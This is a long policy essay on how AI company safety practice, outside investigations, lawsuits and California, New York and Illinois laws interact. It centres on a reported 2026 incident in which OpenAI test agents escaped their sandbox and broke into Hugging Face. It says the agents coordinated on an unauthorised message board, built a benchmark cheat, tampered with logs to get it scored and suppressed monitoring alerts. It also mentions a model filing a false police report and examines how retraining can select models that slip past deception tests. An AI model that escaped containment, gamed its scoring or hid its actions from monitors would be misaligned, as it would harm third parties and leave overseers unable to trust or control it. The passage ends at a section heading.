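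In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with some of their usual safeguards removed. AI agents running on those models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get information for their tasks. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. People inside OpenAI became important only afterwards, because the company held the records of what the agents had done.

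OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. The following week METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, called on companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them. The Decoder covered the proposal in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR grew out of the testing team at the Alignment Research Center, which Holly Elmore had expected to gain bargaining power from public suspicion. Within weeks of the announcement, OpenAI let two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research work on its premises for a total of six days.

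*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 26 August 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt's summary, they had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it, sometimes by tampering with logs.

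The investigation partly fits Elmore's prediction, since an evaluator gained access to the company soon after a public embarrassment. But OpenAI set the scope, asking the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR, which took no payment, listed several subjects it did not cover, including earlier incidents during training, a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat.

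Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* online pointed to further limits. The investigators had seven set questions and could not query the model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They did not have time to read all the material, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to analyse it, and one of those models had played a small part in the attack. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials and gave its submission an innocent description, but the analysing model did not make clear that the agent had acted maliciously. The investigators caught this error on a second look.

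One reader said no other industry would call such an investigation independent, since OpenAI could redact the text and decide whether to invite METR again. The reader wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. This is a fair criticism of the arrangement, but it probably undervalues the result. OpenAI let the investigators return twice when their first two days were too short, and the investigators said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The narrow scope was a bigger problem, because nobody independent examined the rest of the agents' activity.

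### What California's lawyers relied on

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public and that the attack was foreseeable. An outsider can show that the attack happened, but a prosecutor needs to know what OpenAI's staff knew to show that the company should have foreseen it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* so depends heavily on information from inside OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) and *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026) describe further allegations that also draw on inside information.

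| What Bonta alleges | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|
| OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times during testing | OpenAI's admission to his office |
| OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face | OpenAI's own account |
| Agents suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring | An OpenAI disclosure in October |
| More capable models are harder to supervise | An OpenAI research report in November |
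| OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring it had promised | OpenAI's published safety framework |
| About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack | The same figures as METR's |
| Rapid progress could soon cause a loss of control | Current and former OpenAI employees |

The suit relies mainly on disclosures by the company and its staff. Bonta's lawyers probably got the agent counts from METR's report, but METR had taken them from OpenAI's records.

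State officials had also begun to act before METR published anything. A coalition that included Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird demanded transparency from OpenAI in early August. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, two days before METR's report. By then OpenAI had said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's subpoena followed on 30 September. METR's report may have influenced it, but so may the news a week earlier that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health database.

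The figure of 80 incidents is the best evidence in the case that internal records and outside legal power work better together. OpenAI had made only 27 of the incidents public, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). A state investigation revealed that there were at least 53 more, which the state could learn only because someone at OpenAI had noticed and counted them. Some of them may have harmed nobody outside the company. Bonta's office says OpenAI still refuses to describe them in detail and has answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

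Campaigners also used information from inside the labs. A few days before Bonta sued, four groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued five AI companies. The opening of the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on press reports of rogue agents and on the companies' own warnings. One warning, from Anthropic's securities filing, is that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Another is from a Google DeepMind paper on the dangers of human-level AI, which the complaint cites through a news article. Safety research can therefore be used in a lawsuit even if the researchers never intended it.

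The link to legislation is weaker. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* covers METR's report alongside SB 813, a California bill on independent verification of AI systems that the legislature passed at about the same time. But legislators introduced the bill in 2025, so the report could at most have helped it through its final votes.

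The lawsuit may also discourage the disclosures it depends on. OpenAI reported in early October that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and Bonta used the report against the company within six weeks. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major lab had identified. If he is right about the other labs, their lawyers now have a reason to advise them to publish less about the problem. Publishing less is also legally risky, though, because Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety measures.

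### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say which information was involved.

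Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers said in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its short-term interests. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the letter with an internal memo as well as its public statement.

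Both accounts could be largely true. A researcher helping an evaluator may honestly think a detail is necessary even though company policy classes it as secret. OpenAI does have secrets worth protecting, including details of unreleased models that rivals or hostile governments would want. But it also wrote the policy, and almost any fact about a serious failure is sensitive.

The effect of the dismissals on the remaining staff may matter more than who was right, because it affects how much evidence reaches outsiders. Employees who don't know which message crossed the line will probably send fewer messages. The three researchers feared this and wrote that the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. Legal protection would not obviously help, since California's SB 53 covers reports to the authorities or to managers rather than conversations with an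 evaluator.

OpenAI kept publishing unwelcome results after the dismissals. About a month later, it reported that more capable models are harder to supervise. But the company approved that paper, and the dismissals threaten the informal contact through which evaluators learn what to ask for. Outsiders would find it hard to tell if that contact had stopped. One sign would be whether METR or another evaluator gets equal or better access after the next serious incident.

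### The argument about warning shots

Some people who want a pause in AI development think safety staff harm that cause by doing their jobs well. They hope for warning shots, meaning failures serious enough to alarm people but which leave time to recover. Safety teams fix the small failures that the public would have noticed. If those fixes are only superficial, the serious fault remains, models look safer than they are, and the political will for outside action never forms.

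Suppose, as an invented example, that an alarming incident has a 60% chance of occurring without the fixes and a 30% chance with them, and that half of such incidents lead to a strict law. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 20% without the law and 5% with it. Without the fixes, the law passes 30% of the time and the overall risk is 15.5%. With them, the law passes 15% of the time, and if they leave the serious fault untouched, the overall risk rises to 17.75%. But if the fixes also cut the risk of catastrophe by 13%, the overall risk is about 15.4%, slightly lower than without them. The dispute is therefore largely about how far the fixes address the serious fault, and whether a company would go without them if its safety staff left.

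In an online debate in autumn 2026, one participant argued that commercial progress would have halted if researchers had refused to keep patching chatbots' behavior. The example was Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which threatened and insulted users in 2023. OpenAI's later work made GPT-4 much better behaved, but the participant believed this had changed only the surface, and pointed to later problems with GPT-4o. Another participant replied that the company would have hired less responsible people to do the same work. In this second participant's view, a refusal might have led to a few more warning signs, but someone would still have supplied the polite chatbot that customers wanted.

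The participants then argued over xAI as a comparison, because it had few researchers working on long-term safety. Its chatbot Grok once called itself "MechaHitler", and the first participant thought such failures had cost the company customers. The other thought xAI had few customers because its models were neither first nor best. The Grok episode was an obvious failure by a lab with little safety work, and it caused much less political alarm than the attack on Hugging Face. One person suggested that observers expect careless companies to fail and blame the company, but take a failure at a lab with a serious safety team as a sign that nobody knows how to prevent it. If so, safety work inside labs makes the remaining failures more persuasive as warning shots. A sceptic replied that the general public doesn't draw such distinctions, and gave the example of Chernobyl, which damaged the reputation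 of every nuclear operator.

The head of a programme that trains safety researchers, who acknowledged an interest because many of its alumni work at the companies, raised several objections to the warning-shot argument, including that the next failure might kill people and nobody can choose its size. A member of OpenAI's alignment team, who also had an interest, added that people who make things worse now in order to make them better later usually only make them worse. Others answered that declining to cover up recklessness is different from causing harm, and that a person may reasonably let a small harm happen to prevent a much larger one. Whether that is morally right is arguable, but the practical objection is strong, because a failure would harm real people and the gain in political will is speculative.

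The events of 2026 also cast doubt on the premise that safety teams remove warning shots. OpenAI had safety staff, and its agents still attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic by most accounts invests more in safety, yet one of its models submitted a false report to Philadelphia's police. Safety teams do not currently seem able to suppress alarming failures, although that could change as models get better at concealing them.

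The argument is strongest against training that removes bad behaviour without addressing its cause, and against safeguards that block bad behaviour without leaving a public trace. It is weakest against preserving logs, especially if a regulator can read them and the company cannot delete them. Giving outside assessors access also exposes faults, unless the company shows them only what makes it look good.

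Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, may help researchers find deception that ordinary tests miss. But if a test flags a model as deceptive, a company could retrain it in several different ways and release whichever version passes. The test would then have helped the company select a model that deceives without failing the test. Publishing every failed test would reduce this danger, because outsiders could see how many attempts the company had made.

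Monitoring is the hardest case because it can prevent the incidents that give outsiders evidence. If OpenAI had caught its agents in the first hour, they would not have broken into Hugging Face, and there might have been no lawsuit. Outsiders could still have learned the essential facts if OpenAI had reported the attempt, so disclosure can preserve much of the evidence without the damage. But a failed escape is less alarming than a successful break-in, and the attorneys general might not have investigated if OpenAI had stopped the agents in time.

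### Whether to stay, refuse or resign

The dismissals intensified a wider argument over whether safety researchers should remain at AI companies. One person in the autumn debate thought anyone doing alignment work at OpenAI was at best powerless and should now blow the whistle. The member of OpenAI's alignment team disagreed and said staff across the company had clearly heard the warnings. That employee asked outsiders to judge by actions, which is sensible, but outsiders first need a way to see those actions.

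Safety staff who stay at AI companies can keep producing evidence. One researcher estimated that the most promising safety experiments would cost tens of millions of dollars per attempt on rented computing power, which few outside the companies could afford. Staff are also the only people who can notice that someone has deleted a log or left an incident out of a public count. But outsiders get no evidence from them if none of their findings leave the company, or if the company hides incidents from its own staff. Another participant thought such secrecy would itself justify a public complaint.

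Someone who refuses specific work keeps at least some of this access. For example, a researcher could decline to hide a symptom in a model's behaviour but go on investigating its cause. This suits the warning-shot argument better than leaving does, because the researcher stops helping to hide the problem but can still observe and report it from inside. Even if the company reassigns the task, a written refusal may be useful later as a dated record that somebody warned the company. Prosecutors look for such records when trying to show that an accident was foreseeable.

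Resignations attract attention quickly, as Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic did in Britain. People who leave can speak without their employer's permission, although confidentiality agreements may still limit what they reveal. But they stop learning from the inside, and the field moves so fast that their knowledge goes out of date within months. A resignation therefore helps outsiders most when the person knows something important that the company will not publish.

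If many safety researchers left together, the company would lose much of its ability to find and record faults. Some participants in the debate accepted this and suggested that a few people stay behind to report misconduct. Others preferred a collective threat to leave unless the company worked seriously towards an international agreement. One participant warned that such threats would lose their force within 3 to 24 months, once companies no longer needed additional staff. A threat may succeed without anyone leaving, which would preserve the supply of evidence. Staff could also use it to ask for something narrower than a treaty, such as full access for investigators after a serious incident.

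Researchers can also move to an outside evaluator, as Joe Benton did when he left Anthropic for METR. They bring their knowledge of how a lab works, and if they know which records exist, they can request those specifically. But once they leave, they depend on the company for access, so the move is more useful where a regulator can require the company to grant it.

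## How laboratory safety methods become legal requirements

A government that wants to require safety tests has to decide what companies should test for, but few officials have ever tested a frontier model. Since 2023, AI companies have tested new models for dangerous abilities and published rules about what they will do with the results. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have written parts of that practice into law. This is the best documented of the claimed synergies, because companies date their policies and legislatures record their reasons.

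### Tests tied to thresholds

A company using the method starts by naming an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. It designs tests for that ability and decides in advance which results count as crossing a threshold. For each threshold, it lists safeguards, such as filters that block questions about weapons or stronger protection against theft of the model. If a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company stops training it or withholds it until they are. People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on such a rule, because it restricts nobody until a model crosses a threshold.

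Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, published a general proposal for policies of this kind. METR had already advised Anthropic, which thanked it for its help, so a lab and an outside group developed the method together.

Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at level 3 than at level 2. In a later review, Anthropic (2026) explains that it left level 4 and above largely undefined until it better understood what such models could do. The company hoped that the policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as conditions for launching a model, that rivals would adopt similar policies, and that the idea might eventually inform legislation. OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, only days before the Seoul summit,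 so pressure from governments may have mattered as much as Anthropic's example.

### From company policy to statute

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies made the method an international commitment. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could enforce the promise.

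The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter agree to write a safety framework, define risk tiers, test their models against them and go ahead with a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. They must usually involve outside evaluators too. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

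California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, two years and ten days after Anthropic published its policy. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the final text as closely tracking California's in many respects.

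New York's law differs from California's in a few ways. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts. The Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can make rules. This power may be the most important part of the Act, since the office could make companies' duties more specific without a new statute. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

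Illinois followed with a similar law on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins describe it as the first in the United States to require annual compliance audits by independent third parties, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of its duties begin only in 2028.

| Text | What it takes over | What it makes binding | What it weakens or leaves out |
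|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Thresholds, tests and safeguards worked out with METR | Nothing in law | Safeguards for level 4 and above |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Thresholds, safeguards and the promise to stop | Nothing in law | Specific thresholds and tests |
| EU code, July 2025 | Risk tiers, tests, outside evaluation and a decision on whether to proceed | For signatories, a way to meet duties in the AI Act | A common level of acceptable risk |
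| SB 53, September 2025 | Thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, as topics a framework must cover (section 22757.12(a)) | Publishing a framework and complying with it | The promise to stop, and any required threshold, test or outside assessor |
| RAISE Act, final version, March 2026 | California's framework model | The same, with faster incident reports and an office that can make rules | Outside audits and whistleblower protection |
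| Illinois law, July 2026 | California's framework model | The same, with a yearly independent audit | A common level of acceptable risk |

The promise to stop is most explicit in texts that nobody can enforce. The European code includes a version of it, but each company decides for itself whether a risk is acceptable. The American states left it out, but a company that writes such a promise into its own framework has to keep it.

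### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

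A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten topics. Two of these, the thresholds a company uses to identify dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it applies as a result, are the core of the 2023 method (section 22757.12(a)(2) and (3)). Other topics include outside assessment, protecting a model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy of it) and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

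When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. This summary is due every three months by default, but the developer can propose another reasonable schedule.

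Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
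- a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

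Fines depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the attorney general can sue for them. Accounts of the law give different figures, perhaps because late amendments, listed in an analysis by the California Legislature, lowered the limit from $10 million. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law without risking this fine.

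### Why existing practice helped the legislature

California's legislators recorded the connection between company policies and SB 53, so the evidence for it does not rest on similar wording alone. In finding (l), they declared that the major developers had already "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", but that not all developers reported enough and reporting should therefore be mandatory. The law also builds on existing practice by accepting the required disclosures in a system card or model card, the safety document that labs already publish with a new model.

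The influence came partly through academics. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* explains that the bill was meant to implement the report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. New York borrowed most clearly from California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* shows that the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

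The influence of company policies on the European code is less certain. Anthropic says that voluntary policies like its own helped to inform the code, but a company is a poor judge of its own influence. The AI Act does direct officials to take international approaches into account when they develop codes of practice, so the drafters probably studied the companies' frameworks, though this doesn't show what they took from them.

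Existing practice is useful to a legislature in part because it shows that a measure is feasible. In his veto message on SB 1047, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Newsom rejected any solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". By the time the legislature passed SB 53, several companies had been running the tests for a year or more. Anthropic had also begun using its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, including automated filters for chemical and biological weapons content. These examples would have made it harder for another company to argue that such measures were impossible.

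Only the easier measures have been proven so far, and nobody has shown that a single company can meet the requirements that the most dangerous models would call for. Anthropic cites a report on protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

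The labs also gave legislators a vocabulary. A bill can require a company to define "thresholds" and apply "mitigations" because people in the field already know roughly what those words mean. The American laws follow the structure of the labs' frameworks but leave the technical content to the companies. None of them specifies a test or a result that would count as failing it.

A law that requires what some companies already do is easier for those companies to follow, and it can divide the industry. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. OpenAI opposed the law, but Wiener could point to Anthropic as a leading developer that accepted it.

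A rule that careful companies can follow with almost no extra effort changes little about what they do. Its benefits have to come from making less careful companies do more, requiring incident reports that nobody had to file before, and making it riskier for companies to drop practices they have adopted. How much companies' voluntary work reduces demand for stricter rules is a separate question.

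Advocacy groups helped turn the companies' methods into law. The California Legislature lists three as the sources of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had frameworks when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so a workable method was not enough to get a law signed. The Californian case fits the pattern in which success needs both a method and the political will to impose it, but two bills in one state can't show how much each contributed.

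### A duty to follow one's own rules

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own safety framework, but it does not set the level of safety the framework must achieve. Suppose two companies test how much their models help novices with a dangerous laboratory procedure. The first has promised extra safeguards if a model raises the novices' success rate by 10 percentage points, and the second if it raises it by 40. Both models raise it by 25 points, and both companies release them without extra safeguards. Only the first company has broken the law, although the models are equally dangerous, whereas a law that set a common limit would treat both companies alike.

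The first company's lawyers would probably advise it to promise less next time. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog for AI companies, told Fortune that under the Californian law "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

Legislators have considered rules closer to a common standard. California's SB 1047 and New York's original bill would both have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company would have had to justify the risk itself, and a court could have found its framework inadequate. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and New York's final law follows the one California later passed.

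There is a serious case for starting with companies' own rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with twelve co-authors, describes an evidence dilemma in which governments may entrench the wrong rules if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, while the state collects evidence it can use to write better rules later. Some of the report's contributors have since taken jobs that give them a stake in the result, including one at Anthropic, one at OpenAI, and one at the Californian office that receives the incident reports.

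Anthropic's experience with biology tests supports the argument. Its models now pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly, so these tests no longer show that the risk is low, though they don't show that it is high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models had appeared before it finished. If legislators had written a pass mark into law in 2023, the law would now rely on tests that can't establish whether the risk is high or low. This is a good reason to let a regulator update the standard, as New York's new office might, but a weaker reason to let each company set its own.

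### What Anthropic changed in 2026

A company that must follow its own safety framework can loosen that duty by weakening the framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, reorganised that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update so far and note that the old one had committed Anthropic to pausing development in some circumstances.

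The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards for the most capable models are now in the second group. Anthropic also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as public targets it will grade itself on rather than hard commitments. In exchange, it promises a detailed report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, a review by outside experts with little or nothing redacted. Its models at the time did not yet require that review, but the company was running trials of it.

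Anthropic gave three reasons: tests had proved too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. In 2023 it had hoped that governments would see the danger by the time models reached those levels and help impose the safeguards on everyone. That help had not come, and the company concluded that it could not keep the stricter promises by itself.

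Lab safety work may need regulation to last. A single company can keep up measures that are a small burden, but it will find it hard to keep more demanding ones if its rivals do not have to match them. SB 53 did not solve this problem for Anthropic, because it did not require OpenAI or Google to match Anthropic's safeguards.

Rewriting the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy did not by itself alter the document Anthropic uses to comply with SB 53. That document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. However, the state can penalise materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk wherever the company makes them, including in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

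If Anthropic had used the Responsible Scaling Policy as its legal framework, SB 53 would have allowed the same revision. The company would have had to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, and it did in fact publish both on the day the policy took effect. After that, the attorney general could have enforced only the new version. SB 53 does not forbid such a retreat, but it does make it public, which may deter companies that care about their reputation. A company can also avoid the issue by keeping two documents, an ambitious one for the public and a more cautious one for the regulator. Anthropic has continued to revise its voluntary policy, which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

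Legislation has also influenced company policy. Anthropic writes that its approach of setting public but non-binding goals borrows from the transparency laws it had been advocating. It had supported disclosure as a first step for governments, then applied the same approach to promises that had previously been firmer. Its other reasons for the change probably mattered more, but the example shows that a law with light requirements can serve as a model for voluntary policy as well as a minimum standard.

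OpenAI's legal framework, published in May 2026, may show a similar effect. It sorts risks into cyber offence, chemical and other unconventional weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that signatories of the European code must always assess. Like the code, it uses tiers, assigning each risk a "risk tier". California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include harmful manipulation, so the most likely explanation is that OpenAI wrote one document to satisfy both California and the EU.

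### Techniques the laws leave out

Labs take many safety measures that none of these laws require. No American state requires the filters that Anthropic built for its level 3 safeguards, or any particular level of security for model weights. Companies must describe their approach to these measures, but they can change it. Steptoe notes that earlier California proposals included a "kill switch" and third-party audits, which the legislature left out of SB 53.

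Audits have since returned in Illinois, but they check compliance. An auditor may confirm that a company followed its framework without judging whether the framework is any good. The European code comes closer to requiring an outside assessment of the model itself.

The laws also contain little about techniques for controlling AI agents during development, such as monitoring them for deception or isolating them while they try to hack a practice target. SB 53 requires a framework to address the risk that a model will evade oversight inside the company, but summaries of companies' assessments of this risk go to the state in confidence. The summaries would have been public, but late amendments removed them from the disclosure rules. The gap exists partly because the method was invented in 2023, when language models were mostly chatbots and the obvious danger was that a member of the public would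 misuse one after its release. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing the models behind them.

Other techniques are not ready to be written into law. Researchers can train a model to behave well or study what happens inside it, but they have no accepted measurement that an inspector could use to check whether the work had succeeded. A legislature can require any company to report what it did, but to require a technique, it must decide when a company has done it well enough. Filters pose a different problem. They work when a company runs the model on its own computers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them.

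Federal law could change some of this. An Anthropic proposal lists testing models for catastrophic risk and licensing the evaluators among the functions Congress might take on. Licensed evaluators would give a regulator someone other than the developer to judge test results, which the threshold method has lacked since 2023.

### The first year of enforcement

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the first accusation of a violation came within six weeks. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and classified it as a high cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this classification required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models that could also operate alone over long periods, and that this one could not.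 *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company conceded the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for that kind of autonomy.

The dispute exposes a weakness in enforcing rules that a company writes for itself. OpenAI wrote the text and explained its reading of the ambiguous passage in the safety report that accompanied the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, did not find the passage ambiguous. If a court agreed with him, good faith would not necessarily protect OpenAI, because the good-faith exception covers misleading statements, not failure to follow the framework. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

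In September the Midas Project made the simpler accusation that OpenAI had not followed its new legal framework, in which the company had promised to assess each new model in four risk categories and assign it a tier in each. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

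SB 53 requires a large developer to publish, no later than the release, a summary of the assessments it made under its legal framework and their results. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law, and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit regulatory requirements. That answer is partly convincing for cyberattacks and weapons, because the company published assessments under a different heading. It is much less convincing for loss of control. Three proven violations could cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

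These accusations show one way the law has made outside pressure more useful. When Google was slow to publish its safety report in 2025, campaigners could only accuse it of breaking a promise. The Midas Project can now accuse a company of breaking the law, using public documents that the law requires. But it cannot itself sue under SB 53, so enforcement depends on the attorney general, and neither accusation has led to a publicly reported fine.

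The attack on Hugging Face tested a different part of the law, and the state concluded that it did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which is far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The bill might have covered the attack before late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. The agents' tampering with logs arguably came under the remaining category, on deceiving the developer. But the deception would have had to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could have replied that it happened during a test.

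OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but in August asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By then the company faced inquiries from several attorneys general and had an interest in clear rules that would also bind its competitors.

When Bonta sued OpenAI in November, the caption of the complaint cited California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so it would take 400 proven violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53. But the older laws have advantages for a prosecutor. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, whereas Bonta also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take any profits from the alleged violations.

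OpenAI's published commitments also matter in this case because California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled the public by failing to follow its own internal policies. If he wins the orders he wants, a judge may have to decide how securely a company must isolate an experimental agent and how closely it must monitor the agent. SB 53 leaves both questions to the company's own framework.

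## Whether voluntary safety work delays or weakens regulation

The tests that AI companies adopted voluntarily gave California and New York something specific to require, but they could also make a law look unnecessary. If the leading companies announce that they test every model for dangerous abilities, voters may worry less and fewer of them may ask for a strict law. Legislators may then pass a mild one or turn to another subject. This is called crowding out, a fall in demand for public regulation because companies have already acted voluntarily. It doesn't require bad faith, since safety staff who want a strict law could make one less likely by doing their jobs well.

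### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

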